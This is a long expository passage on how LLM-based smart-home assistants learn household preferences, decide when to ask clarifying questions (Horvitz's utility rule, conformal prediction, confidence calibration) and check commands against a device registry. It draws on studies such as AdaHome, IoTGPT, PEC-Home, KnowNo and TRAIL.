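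When a new command arrives, AdaHome retrieves up to ten stored plans with the most similar embeddings and discards any that are not similar enough. Each remaining plan gets the weight

*w* = *S*³ · *e*^(−0.1*t*),

where *S* is the similarity between the old and new commands (1 for a perfect match), *t* is the plan's age in days, and *e* is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Cubing *S* favors close matches, and the second factor halves a plan's weight about every seven days. The score for switching on a device is the weighted average of its past states, counting on as 1 and off as 0.

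Suppose someone says "make it cozy" and AdaHome finds three relevant plans.

| Similarity *S* | Age in days | Heater | Weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | On | 0.597 |
| 0.8 | 10 | Off | 0.188 |
| 0.7 | 1 | On | 0.310 |

The two plans with the heater on have a combined weight of 0.907, out of a total of 1.096. The heater's score is therefore about 0.83, which favors turning it on. AdaHome does the same calculation for every other device. If it finds no similar plan, it falls back on the language model's own reasoning.

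Lim and colleagues tested the memory on 30 artificial sequences of eight commands each. They wrote two alternative preferences for each of five situations. For a movie night, the imaginary user wanted the television on and the living-room light either on or off. Some sequences kept one preference throughout, others included a temporary exception, and the rest switched permanently. The comparison system used the same small model but retrieved past preferences and added them to the prompt.

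| Measure | AdaHome | Preferences added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a stable preference | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| Returned to the old preference after an exception | 80% | 10% |
| Adopted a permanent change | 100% | 30% |
| Average commands needed to adopt it | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The comparison system updated its stored preference whenever the user's choice changed, so one unusual evening could erase its record of a habit. AdaHome took slightly longer to adopt a real change because it still counted older plans. Without memory, the small model reproduced a stable preference only 7.5% of the time. Both preferences in each pair were reasonable, but a guess rarely matched the exact combination of devices the user wanted. The imaginary users' preferences were unusually simple, with only two possibilities per situation. A larger model might also make better use of preferences in its prompt.

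AdaHome's memory covers only whether devices are on or off. It can learn that "cozy" includes the heater, but not that the heater should be at 23 °C or the lamp at 20%. AdaHome learns from approvals and corrections, so it would also learn little from "I'm cold". It would probably treat this as an indirect command, the category the test set gives "I'm shivering", and act without asking for approval. AdaHome sorted commands into categories with only 75.6% accuracy. Lim and colleagues consider this a minor problem because indirect and ambiguous commands go through the same planner, but a sorting error can still remove the user's chance to correct the plan.

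### Preferences that carry over to other devices

In *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) also want the assistant to learn settings and keep using them when the household changes its devices. A preference for air conditioning at 22 °C doesn't directly specify how to set a fan, so their system, IoTGPT, describes preferences by their effect on the home. Its tables record the preferred levels of temperature, brightness, humidity, noise, air quality and security.

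IoTGPT fills in the tables by giving an LLM the history of device use and a catalogue of which commands raise or lower each property. Separate tables cover situations such as sleeping and exercising, and a general one covers everything else. If the user says "make the bedroom ready for sleep", IoTGPT breaks the request into tasks such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming the sleep light. It writes device commands with blanks for the unstated values, then fills the blanks using the table for sleep. If the home has a fan but no air conditioner, IoTGPT can use the same preference for a cool room to choose the fan speed. The user can change the plan before it runs, and IoTGPT saves the correction for next time.

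IoTGPT also stores the individual tasks within a request, which helps when people rephrase it. In a test with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Yu and colleagues ran the same requests twice, rewording them the second time. The success rate rose by 9.87%. A version that stored only whole requests improved by 1.37%, because it often failed to recognize a reworded request.

Fifteen people aged 24 to 32 then rated how well IoTGPT followed preferences in two simulated homes. The second home had a fan and a smart window in place of the first home's air conditioner and thermostat. On a seven-point scale, participants gave IoTGPT's device settings an average of 6.02 in the first home and 5.57 in the second. SAGE, which searches the user's past requests, received 3.04 and 3.18. The preferences came from 100 past interactions that GPT-4o invented, not from the participants themselves. IoTGPT extracted the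 preferences, and the researchers explained them to the participants. The ratings therefore support the claim that IoTGPT can carry a known preference over to a new device, but they don't show that it can discover what real people like.

Even one person's preferences can conflict. Someone may want the bedroom both cool and quiet but have a noisy air conditioner. IoTGPT turns it on anyway, because its catalogue lists each command's main effect but not side effects such as noise.

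### Commands that get shorter over time

A household that trusts its assistant to remember may also start giving it less detail. Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly refer to the same thing with the same partner use shorter and shorter descriptions. *PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset to test whether assistants can still understand commands as people leave more out. It contains 1,780 conversations, each with four commands that become progressively less complete.

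The researchers generated device operations for a virtual home with 12 types of device, including personal settings for each imaginary user. GPT-4o then wrote matching commands. In one part of the dataset, three people with different preferences share a home. In the other, each person has two preferences for a device, and the right one depends on conditions in the home.

The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when the researchers let it search past commands and the operations that followed them. For each new command, it received the three closest matches.

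| Level | What the command omits | Example | Accuracy, three residents | Accuracy, changing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | "turn on the bedroom air conditioner and set the temperature to 26 degrees" | 93.07% | 91.57% |
| 2 | Room | "can you set the air conditioner to 26 degrees at 10:00 PM?" | 92.70% | 88.34% |
| 3 | Room, operation and value | "Can you do something with the air conditioner before I sleep?" | 76.05% | 61.24% |
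| 4 | Everything but the device | "Could you take care of it for me tonight?" (after mentioning the air conditioner) | 55.71% | 50.70% |

The record of past commands helped. Without it, GPT-4o's accuracy at level 4 in the three-person homes was only 1.40%, even with a worked example in the prompt. Leaving the room out of a command hardly mattered when GPT-4o could look it up. Even with the record, though, GPT-4o failed on nearly half of the shortest commands.

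Shan and colleagues trained two smaller models on part of the dataset and tested them without access to past commands. The models improved on complete commands but still failed on the shortest ones. This is to be expected, since training on other people's commands cannot reveal what a particular user asked for last week.

An assistant can also fail when it has the right record. The researchers examined 100 errors by a small model that could search past commands. In 38 of them, the model did not use the relevant history, and in another 39 it left out the room or chose the wrong one. In one example, a user asked for "that thing with the air conditioner". The earlier command had switched it on at 07:13, but the model chose 07:00. Adding unrelated commands to the record also made it harder for several systems to find the relevant ones.

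A person might not care about those 13 minutes, so the score partly measures memory for arbitrary details. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers excluded models that reason at length because they respond more slowly. Newer models may do better. But nearly all the test commands are meant to name a device, whereas an assistant that hears only "make it cozy" must also work out which devices are involved.

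### When residents disagree

AdaHome stores the meaning of a command, the time and the resulting device states, but not who spoke. If one resident's idea of "cozy" includes the heater and another's does not, AdaHome averages their plans together. The result will usually match the preference of the person who gives the command more often, even when the other person is speaking.

Recognizing the speaker would solve only part of the problem. PEC-Home tests whether an assistant can find the right person's preference, but its dataset doesn't include residents objecting when the assistant follows someone else's. In a real home, two people may want different temperatures from the same thermostat at the same time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an assistant serving several people needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts, which models do not learn from training built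 around a single user. Without one, a model may favor whoever sounds more assertive. The household could choose to follow the last person who spoke or the person who is in the room, but more data about what each resident likes won't determine which rule is fair.

Some people want to stop other residents from changing their settings. In design workshops for *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), a neurodivergent participant asked for a way to lock their settings so that a sister couldn't change them. The paper reports that users were very satisfied with how the resulting prototype handled conflicts, and 36 people gave the prototype an average score of 4.2 out of 5. That score covers the whole prototype, so it is only weak evidence that it settles disputes well.

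### Exceptions, old habits and silence

The Nest, the first mass-market learning thermostat in the United States, went on sale in late 2011 and built a weekly schedule from the temperature changes people made. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed one. Most were satisfied with the device overall, largely because it was much easier to use than their old thermostat. They were less happy with its learning, because it could not distinguish routine adjustments from temporary ones.

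One man told the researchers in February that his Nest thermostat seemed to understand what was comfortable for him. By August he was considering removing it, calling it "too controlling and not enough adaptive to our immediate needs". His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat learned the lower temperature as a daily preference.

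The interviews may understate such problems for other residents. In 15 of the 19 households, the researchers spoke only to the person in charge of the thermostat, and 18 of the 19 people in that role were men. Many participants were also technically skilled, yet they struggled to work out what the Nest was learning about them.

Yang and Newman suggest that future home systems let users flag exceptions. This is easier with a spoken assistant, because the user can add "just for tonight", but the assistant must keep that detail. In one of AdaHome's test sequences, the user asks for "cozy evening mode", mentions a headache and wants the light off as well as the heater on. AdaHome would probably reduce this to "cozy" before storing it, which removes the reason for the exception. It would then rely on requests from other evenings to outweigh this one.

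A new household has few evenings to do that. Suppose the user in the earlier heater example has a fever and wants the heater off when she says "make it cozy". If that plan has a similarity of 0.9, its initial weight is 0.729, and the heater's score falls from 0.83 to just under 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.50, the heater would stay off the next time too. Waiting does not help, because all four plans lose weight at the same rate, so the average changes only when new plans are added.

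The assistant can also keep following old habits for the same reason. If the only similar plan is from last winter, its weight is tiny but is still the entire total, so any device that was on then gets a score of 1. Someone who has since bought warmer curtains or had a baby may get last winter's "cozy" settings on the first cold evening. AdaHome's confirmation step lets them correct this, if the assistant still asks. Lim and colleagues expect the memory to reduce the need for repeated confirmations, but that would also leave fewer chances to discover that a habit has changed.

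An assistant that skips confirmation has to learn from what people do afterwards, but it can't distinguish a wrong action that nobody corrects from a right one. ACHE's dimming tests had this weakness even with one person in the room. In a shared home, residents may leave a setting alone because they disagree about it. *Thermostat wars?*, a study of how households negotiate temperature, found that people were less likely to adjust the thermostat on days when they had a conflict over it. Women also reported discomfort more often than men. An assistant that treats an unchanged thermostat as approval could therefore learn a setting that some residents dislike.

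In *Longitudinal monitoring of twenty homes reveals spatiotemporal dynamics*, Kang, Pathak and colleagues (2026) sent short surveys to residents' phones at random times to distinguish residents who were satisfied from those who had just not complained. They also asked residents to change the temperature through an app, so the record showed who made each change. A home assistant could do the same, but residents would have more questions to answer.

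## Asking before acting when a request is unclear

An assistant could ask before it changes anything, whereas a survey can reveal an unwanted setting only after someone has put up with it. A cold speaker can answer "Should I turn up the heating or stop the fan?" in a few seconds. If the assistant guesses wrong, she stays cold until she notices the mistake, and then she still has to explain what she wanted. Asking also works on a household's first evening, when there are no past commands to search, and it can reveal exceptions, such as when someone with a fever wants the heater off.

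Language models don't reliably ask for clarification on their own. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they can recognize an ambiguous question but rarely ask about it, and ask even less when the prompt includes retrieved information. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test in which models tended to make up the missing details of a request. A designer who wants an assistant to ask therefore has to decide when it should ask and what it should say.

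### "Which one?" and "Shall I?"

When a request is unclear, an assistant can ask a clarification question, such as "Should I turn up the heating or stop the fan?", or ask for confirmation, such as "Shall I set the thermostat to 23 °C?" AdaHome does the latter when it asks the user to approve its plan. The better choice depends on the assistant's confidence in its best guess.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the speaker wants more heating, a 30% chance that she wants the fan off, and a 20% chance that she wants something else. If the assistant asks only about the heating, half the answers will be "no", and it will still have to find out what she wants. If it asks about both the heating and the fan, it will learn what she wants 80% of the time. If the chance that she wants heating is 95%, mentioning the fan only makes the question longer. A confirmation is also useful when the assistant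 is almost sure but a mistake would be serious.

People often act on an unclear instruction without first asking what it means. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people and LLMs in a task where one partner tells the other how to arrange blocks. In one exchange, the instruction mentioned "the previous one", which had two possible meanings. The human builder picked the wrong one, had to redo the work and then asked, "like that?" An LLM asked at the start which one the speaker meant. The human builders almost never asked directly about ambiguous wording. Acting first is reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo, as it is with blocks or a lamp.

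Clarifying questions are a normal part of following instructions. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or waiting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a general rule for when software should act on a guess about what its user wants. Horvitz developed the rule at Microsoft Research with LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

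The rule compares the expected utility of each choice, which is its average value to the user. Let *p* be the probability that she wants the action. Then

*EU*(act) = *p* · *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, unwanted).

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, each with its own pair of utilities. The software picks the choice with the highest expected utility. Each expected utility is linear in *p*, so the best choice changes only where two lines cross. There are usually two such thresholds. The software does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one.

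Suppose a speaker says "I'm cold" and the assistant's best guess is that they want the heating turned up. Let *p* be the chance that this guess is right. For illustration, acting has a utility of 1 if the guess is right and −2 if it is wrong. Asking "Shall I turn up the heating?" has a utility of 0.7 if the guess is right, since the question is a small nuisance, and 0.3 if it is wrong, since the speaker then has to say what they want. Horvitz put his utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the thresholds.

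*EU*(act) = *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

*EU*(ask) = 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

Acting is better than asking only when 3*p* − 2 is greater than 0.3 + 0.4*p*, where *p* is the probability that the assistant has interpreted the command correctly. This requires *p* to be above 2.3/2.6, or about 0.88, so an assistant that is 80% sure should ask. The threshold depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be.

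| Action | Utility if wrong | Act without asking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | −0.2 | 0.63 |
| Turn up the heating | −2 | 0.88 |
| Unlock the door | −50 | 0.994 |

The assistant can therefore turn on a lamp when it is only moderately sure. For the lock, it would need to estimate *p* to within a fraction of a percentage point, so in practice it should never unlock the door on a guess.

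A better question raises the confidence threshold for acting without asking. If the assistant asks "Heating up or fan off?" and the answer is just as useful when its best guess was wrong, asking is worth 0.7 whether or not that guess was right. The threshold then rises to 0.90 for the heating and 0.75 for the lamp, but barely changes for the lock.

Doing nothing makes sense when the remark may not have been meant for the assistant. Suppose the speaker either wants more heating, with probability *p*, or is talking to a friend on the telephone. Doing nothing is worth 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the other utilities stay the same. Its expected value is then 1 − *p*, which is higher than that of asking when *p* is below 0.5. The assistant should therefore ask only when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.88.

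A household might disagree with any of these numbers. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also suggests that a system do less when unsure, as a compromise between acting and asking. If LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. A home assistant could similarly raise the thermostat by one degree instead of three.

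### Estimating the chance of being right

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. LookOut got its estimate from a text classifier that Horvitz trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and LookOut kept learning from each user's behavior. LookOut had to recognize only one goal. A home assistant has many possible actions and can't count on hundreds of labeled examples of each.

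A simple alternative is to ask the language model how confident it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A model that always claims to be 95% sure but is right half the time scores about 0.45. If it admitted to being 50% sure, it would score 0.25. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875.

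Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. A person who took the same test with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting honest confidence in those guesses. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, which scored 0.367.

Some questions had answers a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Like the right response to "I'm cold", these answers depend on a fact outside the model. The models usually stated 25% confidence, so they identified these answers as guesses. But the test offered four fixed answers and explicitly asked for a probability. An assistant that hears "I'm cold" has to come up with the options itself, and it may miss the right one.

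A model's stated confidence is less useful when the model is small enough to run cheaply in a home. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Under Horvitz's rule with a threshold of 0.88, such a model would act on almost every "I'm cold" instead of asking a question. The stated probability also depends on how the request for it is worded, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that larger models are less affected by this.

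Another method is to give the model the same command many times and count how often it picks each action. If 14 of 20 answers turn up the heating, four stop the fan and two mention the window, the estimate of *p* for heating is 0.7. The software should group answers by meaning before counting them, so that "set the thermostat to 23" and "make it two degrees warmer" count as the same answer if the thermostat is currently set to 21 °C. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which groups answers this way and then measures how widely they are spread among the groups.

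A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong about what the speaker wants. In King and colleagues' 2023 study, counting answers would have given a high *p* to a bad guess, turning on all the lights for "I am tired". Generating 20 answers also takes time, because it requires about 20 times as much computation as generating one.

A single probability may also be misleading when a request involves several devices. Suppose "movie night" requires four choices and the assistant is 95% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole plan is right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the assistant should ask if it uses the heating threshold. If all four choices depend on the same guess about what "movie night" means, the chance could be close to 95%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate confidence at each step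 doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole sequence. In its tests of agents taking up to 50 steps, their stated confidence did not consistently beat an estimate based only on the step number.

### A shortlist with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to find how low the model's score for a right answer tends to be, then keeps every option that scores at least that high. It doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots in a system called KnowNo.

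KnowNo has an LLM write four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and adds E, "an option not listed here". It then asks the LLM to choose a letter and records the probability the model gives to each. If the user accepts an error rate of ε, conformal prediction produces a shortlist *C* such that

*P*(right option is in *C*) ≥ 1 − ε.

Suppose a household labels 99 past requests with the action it wanted and accepts an error rate of 10%. For each request, the software subtracts from 1 the probability the model gave the right action. It then takes the 90th lowest of the 99 results. If that result is 0.8, the assistant shortlists every option with a probability of at least 0.2 when it hears a new request. For "I'm cold", the model might give 0.55 to heating, 0.30 to stopping the fan and less than 0.2 to everything else. Both of the first two make the shortlist, so the assistant asks the speaker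 to choose between them. For "turn on the kitchen light", only one action would qualify, and the assistant would carry it out.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a worse model has to ask more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials with Google's PaLM-2L. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E, it needed help in 86% to reach the same target.

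In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person, using a model with only partial information about that person's preferences. KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, close to its target of 75%, while the same model without help completed 38%. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers deliberately made the tasks ambiguous, so a home assistant that mostly receives ordinary commands would ask less often. Still, a person who got a question after nine out of ten vague remarks might stop making them.

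The guarantee also depends on the examples. Ren and colleagues used 400 of them in each calibration set, which took 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. The guaranteed error rate is an average over requests like those in the examples. Examples that a household collects in July may be a poor guide to what "I'm cold" means in January. The average also counts an error with a lamp the same as an error with a lock. A designer would have to set a lower ε for the lock, or combine the shortlist with something like Horvitz's utilities.

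Later tests were less encouraging. Ivanova and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, with the tasks in each pair differing in one detail, such as whether a robot should pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when there were several. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models, which were already older models in 2025. In most cases, KnowNo and two similar methods either asked for help on every task or never asked. Having the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate results in most cases. The models often scored their top choice much higher than the rest, which left one option on the shortlist even when the task was unclear. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the model with conformal prediction in mind to reduce the size of the shortlist, and reports smaller shortlists and fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with.

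### Choosing what to ask

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. The answer to "How cold are you?" may not help the assistant choose between the heating and the fan. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) therefore values a question by how much the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal.

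*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a similar measure to train a model called CIGAsk. A simulated user who knows the right answer replies to the model's questions, and each question earns a reward of

log [ *P*(right answer with the reply) / *P*(right answer without it) ].

If a reply raises the probability of the right action from 0.4 to 0.8, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero. The model learns when to ask from a separate part of the reward. The training depends on a simulated user who always knows what he wants, but a real person who feels cold may not know what he wants the assistant to do.

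Ivanova and colleagues use Grice's maxims to argue that a robot should not ask questions with obvious answers. A kitchen robot, for example, should not ask whether to wash vegetables for a salad, because a person who wants them unwashed should say so. The researchers expect a robot to ask about personal preferences, such as which mug to use, but to settle most matters of common sense itself. They accept obvious questions more readily when safety is at stake.

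When an assistant asks a clarifying question, it should also offer only actions it can perform. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a household robot that checks whether an instruction matches exactly one of its skills and gives a complete location. If so, it doesn't ask a question. Otherwise, it offers a few interpretations limited to its skills, the rooms in the house and the current situation. An assistant in the example home could do the same, so that it doesn't offer to close a window that has no motor.

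### Letting people pick a picture of "cozy"

Sometimes a person knows what she wants but finds it hard to describe. *Enhancing Smart Home Interaction through Multimodal Command Disambiguation* (Calò and De Russis, 2024) presents a prototype, built at the Politecnico di Torino, that helps by offering a choice of three descriptions or three pictures. GPT-4 decides whether a command is ambiguous and writes the options, and the image generator DALL-E 3 draws them. According to Politecnico di Torino's *Study on Enhancing Smart Home Interactions Published in Personal and Ubiquitous Computing*, a request for a relaxing atmosphere might call for pictures of different rooms, while a request for the best temperature for sleep might call for text listing temperature ranges.

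Offering three options helps only if they differ. The researchers had the LLM write sets of three captions for 49 commands, with and without an instruction to avoid overlapping meanings. In a numerical comparison, the captions were significantly more varied when the prompt included the instruction.

Thirteen people aged 23 to 34 tried a fixed series of commands, such as "Set romantic lights in the kitchen", and rated the results from 1 to 5.

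| Average rating | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Match with what the participant meant | 3.92 | 3.88 |
| Effectiveness | 3.69 | 4.04 |

With so few participants, these differences are too small to show that either format is better. Pictures convey mood quickly, but they need a screen and may raise expectations too high. One participant complained that the actual color didn't match the picture. A speaker without a screen would have to read all three descriptions aloud, which takes much longer than asking "Heating or fan?"

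The study does not show whether people prefer a choice to a good guess, because every participant received pictures or text to choose from and none had an assistant that acted immediately. At least eight of the 13 participants studied or worked in computing, so they may be more patient with a prototype than other members of a household.

### When a question is unwelcome

In the Torino study, GPT-4 correctly classified 70% of the 55 example commands as clear or ambiguous. Many of its errors were clear commands that it labeled ambiguous. Calò and De Russis consider this the safer kind of error, but it could be the more annoying kind in daily use, because most commands are probably clear. If 90 of a household's 100 commands are clear, an assistant that wrongly questions 30% of those 90 asks 27 unnecessary questions.

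The Torino prototype is designed to store the user's choice and use it to interpret later requests, so it might need to ask what "cozy" means only once. The study covered a single session and did not test this. The stored choice can also become outdated, like any other record of a household's habits.

How much a question bothers the user depends on when the assistant asks it, as well as on how many it asks. Lim and colleagues' list of ambiguous commands for AdaHome includes "i have a migraine" and "the kids are asleep". Neither specifies an action, and both describe situations in which a speaker shouldn't start talking. If an interruption lowers the value of asking by 0.3, whether or not the assistant's best guess is right, the threshold for acting without asking in the heating example falls from 0.88 to about 0.77. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user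 is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold again. If the user is in a hurry, doing nothing is worse, so the software should act at a lower probability.

To find out when people were ready for help, Horvitz and his colleagues also measured how long LookOut's users spent on an email before calling up its scheduling service. People took longer with longer messages, but the increase leveled off. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading, and it could learn an individual user's timing.

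If the user didn't answer, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when it was more confident that the user wanted help, or when it heard the user say "hmmm". Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when someone is too busy to reply. If nobody answers "Heating or fan?", a home assistant could leave both as they are. It could also send the question to the user's phone, but a reply ten minutes later would be of little use to someone who is cold now.

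### When the answer does not help

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people answer its questions correctly, which Ren and colleagues list as a limitation. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) responds by looking for questions that are easy to answer as well as efficient. A person who has heard "Shall I turn up the heating?" many times might say yes without listening. When the assistant's guess is wrong, a one-in-four chance of this lowers the value of asking from 0.3 to −0.35, because the assistant sometimes bothers her with a question and then takes the wrong action anyway.

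Asking about the heating is still worthwhile at moderate values of *p*, but asking provides much weaker protection for the lock. If the assistant is 90% sure and the speaker approves a quarter of its wrong guesses out of habit, asking has an expected utility of about −0.6, which is better than −4.1 for unlocking the door at once but worse than 0 for doing nothing. "Heating or fan?" is harder to answer by habit because "yes" doesn't select either one, although a person may get used to picking the first option.

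People may also choose from a list that leaves out what they want. In the Torino study, one participant said he did not listen to music in a relaxing environment. Another noticed that the assistant had considered the light in her kitchen but not the temperature, which mattered to her when she worked there. A person who sees three attractive pictures may settle for the one closest to what she wants, and the assistant would then store it as her idea of "relaxing". KnowNo's fifth option reduces this risk by letting the person say that the right action isn't on the list and name it. A spoken question can do the same by ending with "or something else?"

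If someone says "I'm cold," an assistant can ask an open question, such as "What would help?" This doesn't rule out any answer, but it takes the speaker more effort than choosing from a list. If she doesn't know why she is cold, she can only guess, whether the question is open or offers a choice between the heating and the fan. The home's sensors may show that the window is open and the fan is running, and telling her this would be more useful than listing options.

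## Limiting the assistant to actions the home can check

A language model that writes device commands as text can write commands that no device could carry out. It might try to turn on an air conditioner the home doesn't have, or set a lamp to 150% brightness. Learning the household's habits or asking a question first doesn't rule this out, because the model still has to write a command. The device registry already lists everything the home can do. The fourth view is that the model should only choose from that list, or that ordinary software should check each command against it before sending the command.

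As long as the registry is accurate, this restriction blocks only commands that would not have worked anyway. The comparison takes almost no time and gives the same result every time, however oddly the user phrased the request. A device would probably reject most impossible commands itself, so the main benefit is that the assistant finds the problem before it replies and can tell the user, instead of announcing a change that never happens.

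### Invalid actions and unwanted ones

An action can be valid and still not be what the speaker wanted. *TRAIL* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) illustrates this with seven requests to three small Qwen2.5 models from 2024. The test home resembles the example home and has lights in the living room and on the balcony, a thermostat set to 21 °C and a front-door lock. The table lists some of the models' mistakes and whether checking against the registry would stop them.

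| Request | Model's size (parameters) | What it wrote | Would a check stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn on the bedroom AC" (there is none) | 7 billion | Turn on the bedroom air conditioner | Yes |
| The same | 1.5 billion | Set the living-room thermostat to 24 °C | No |
| "Set the balcony light to 150%" | 1.5 billion | Brightness 150% | Yes |
| The same | 7 billion | Brightness 100% | No |
| "Turn off the light" | All three | Turn off the living-room light | No |
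| "Make it a bit warmer" | 1.5 billion | Set the thermostat to 24 °C | No |
| "Good night, secure the front door" | 7 billion | Unlock the door, then lock it | No |

The paper calls all three models' answers to the last request invalid, but the registry permits both unlocking and locking. Checking actions against the registry would therefore still let the assistant briefly unlock a door at bedtime.

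Restricting a model to devices that exist could do harm, as the request for the bedroom air conditioner shows. If software only prevented the largest model from naming a nonexistent device, the model might choose the living-room thermostat instead, as the smallest model did. Any check could catch a nonexistent device, but the thermostat command would pass them all. A model that has to choose from a list therefore also needs the option to choose nothing.

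### Choosing a room, a device and an operation

Masood and colleagues built Trail, a system that runs entirely in the home so that private requests stay there and it keeps working when the internet fails. Trail uses JevK5, a decision model with about four billion parameters. A decision model is a language model trained to score a fixed set of options instead of writing text. In each prompt, Trail labels the options with letters and instructs the model to answer with one letter. It then uses the model's probability for each letter as that option's score.

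Trail arranges the registry as a tree, in which each room branches into its devices and each device into its operations. A home with six rooms, six devices per room and four operations per device has 144 possible operations. The model chooses the room the request refers to, then a device in that room, then one of that device's operations, so it scores 16 options instead of 144. Every path through the tree ends in an operation that exists. If a sentence contains several commands, Trail splits it and handles each one separately.

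At each step, the model receives the request, the choices so far and the names of the next options. Choosing the room first suits "turn on the kitchen light" better than "I'm cold". A speaker who feels cold may not name a room, and the model has to choose one before it has information about which rooms contain a heater.

Every list of options also includes "none". If the home has no living-room fan and someone says "turn on the living room fan", the model should choose the living room, then "none". Masood and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 single decisions of this kind. At each level of the tree, up to half of the examples came from requests that Trail should refuse.

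### When Trail acts and when it refuses

Trail does not stop when "none" gets the highest score. It follows the best real option at each step, and then multiplies the three probabilities:

*c* = *P*(room) · *P*(device | room) · *P*(operation | room, device).

If *c* is below 0.27, Trail refuses. The probabilities below are invented to show how the rule works in a home like the one in the example.

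| Request | Room | Device | Operation | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's dark in the living room" | Living room, 0.95 | Light, 0.80 | Turn on, 0.90 | 0.68 | Act |
| "I'm cold" | Living room, 0.45 | Thermostat, 0.55 | Set temperature, 0.95 | 0.24 | Refuse |
| "I'm cold in the living room" | Living room, 0.95 | Thermostat, 0.55 | Set temperature, 0.95 | 0.50 | Act |

In the last row, the speaker adds only the room. The model's uncertainty about whether she wants the heating or the fan is unchanged, but Trail now turns up the heating. The exact product is 0.496, so by the model's estimate, the action is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

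An action can run even when the model's most probable answer at one step was "none". Suppose "none" gets 0.60 at the device step and the thermostat gets 0.35, while the room and the operation get 0.95 each. The product for the thermostat is about 0.32, which is above the 0.27 needed to act. Masood and colleagues postpone the decision to the end so that one uncertain step doesn't determine the outcome. One step can still force a refusal if its best option other than "none" scores below 0.27, because multiplying by later probabilities can't raise the total.

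Masood and colleagues set the threshold using a separate group of requests. A threshold this low suits the score they report, exact match, which counts a request as correct only if every action and refusal equals the reference answer. Refusing a request that the home could meet therefore lowers the score as much as operating the wrong device. Masood and colleagues describe one threshold for both lamps and locks. With the illustrative utilities used earlier, however, acting is better than doing nothing only above 0.17 for the lamp, 0.67 for the heating and 0.98 for the lock.

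Trail also refuses uncertain commands, so the speaker has to work out what to add. The assistant could give a better reply by using the scores the model already produces. If the thermostat and the fan rank first and second, it could ask which one she wants.

### How much is "a bit warmer"?

Some operations also need a value. If the user states one, ordinary software extracts it from the request. The software also does the arithmetic for relative changes, so "2 degrees cooler" changes a setting of 21 °C to 19 °C. If the user gives no amount, the model first chooses from a few evenly spaced values across the device's range, then from values close to that choice. Trail rejects any value outside the range.

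Trail correctly handled six of the seven requests in the small demonstration, but for "make it a bit warmer" it raised the thermostat from 21 to 26 °C. The two larger Qwen2.5 models both chose 22 °C. The thermostat accepted anything from 16 to 30 °C, so checking the value against the registry could not catch the error. Trail may have made this mistake because it asks its model what value within the range the command calls for, without including the current temperature in the question. A rule that limited vague requests to a change of one or two degrees would have prevented it.

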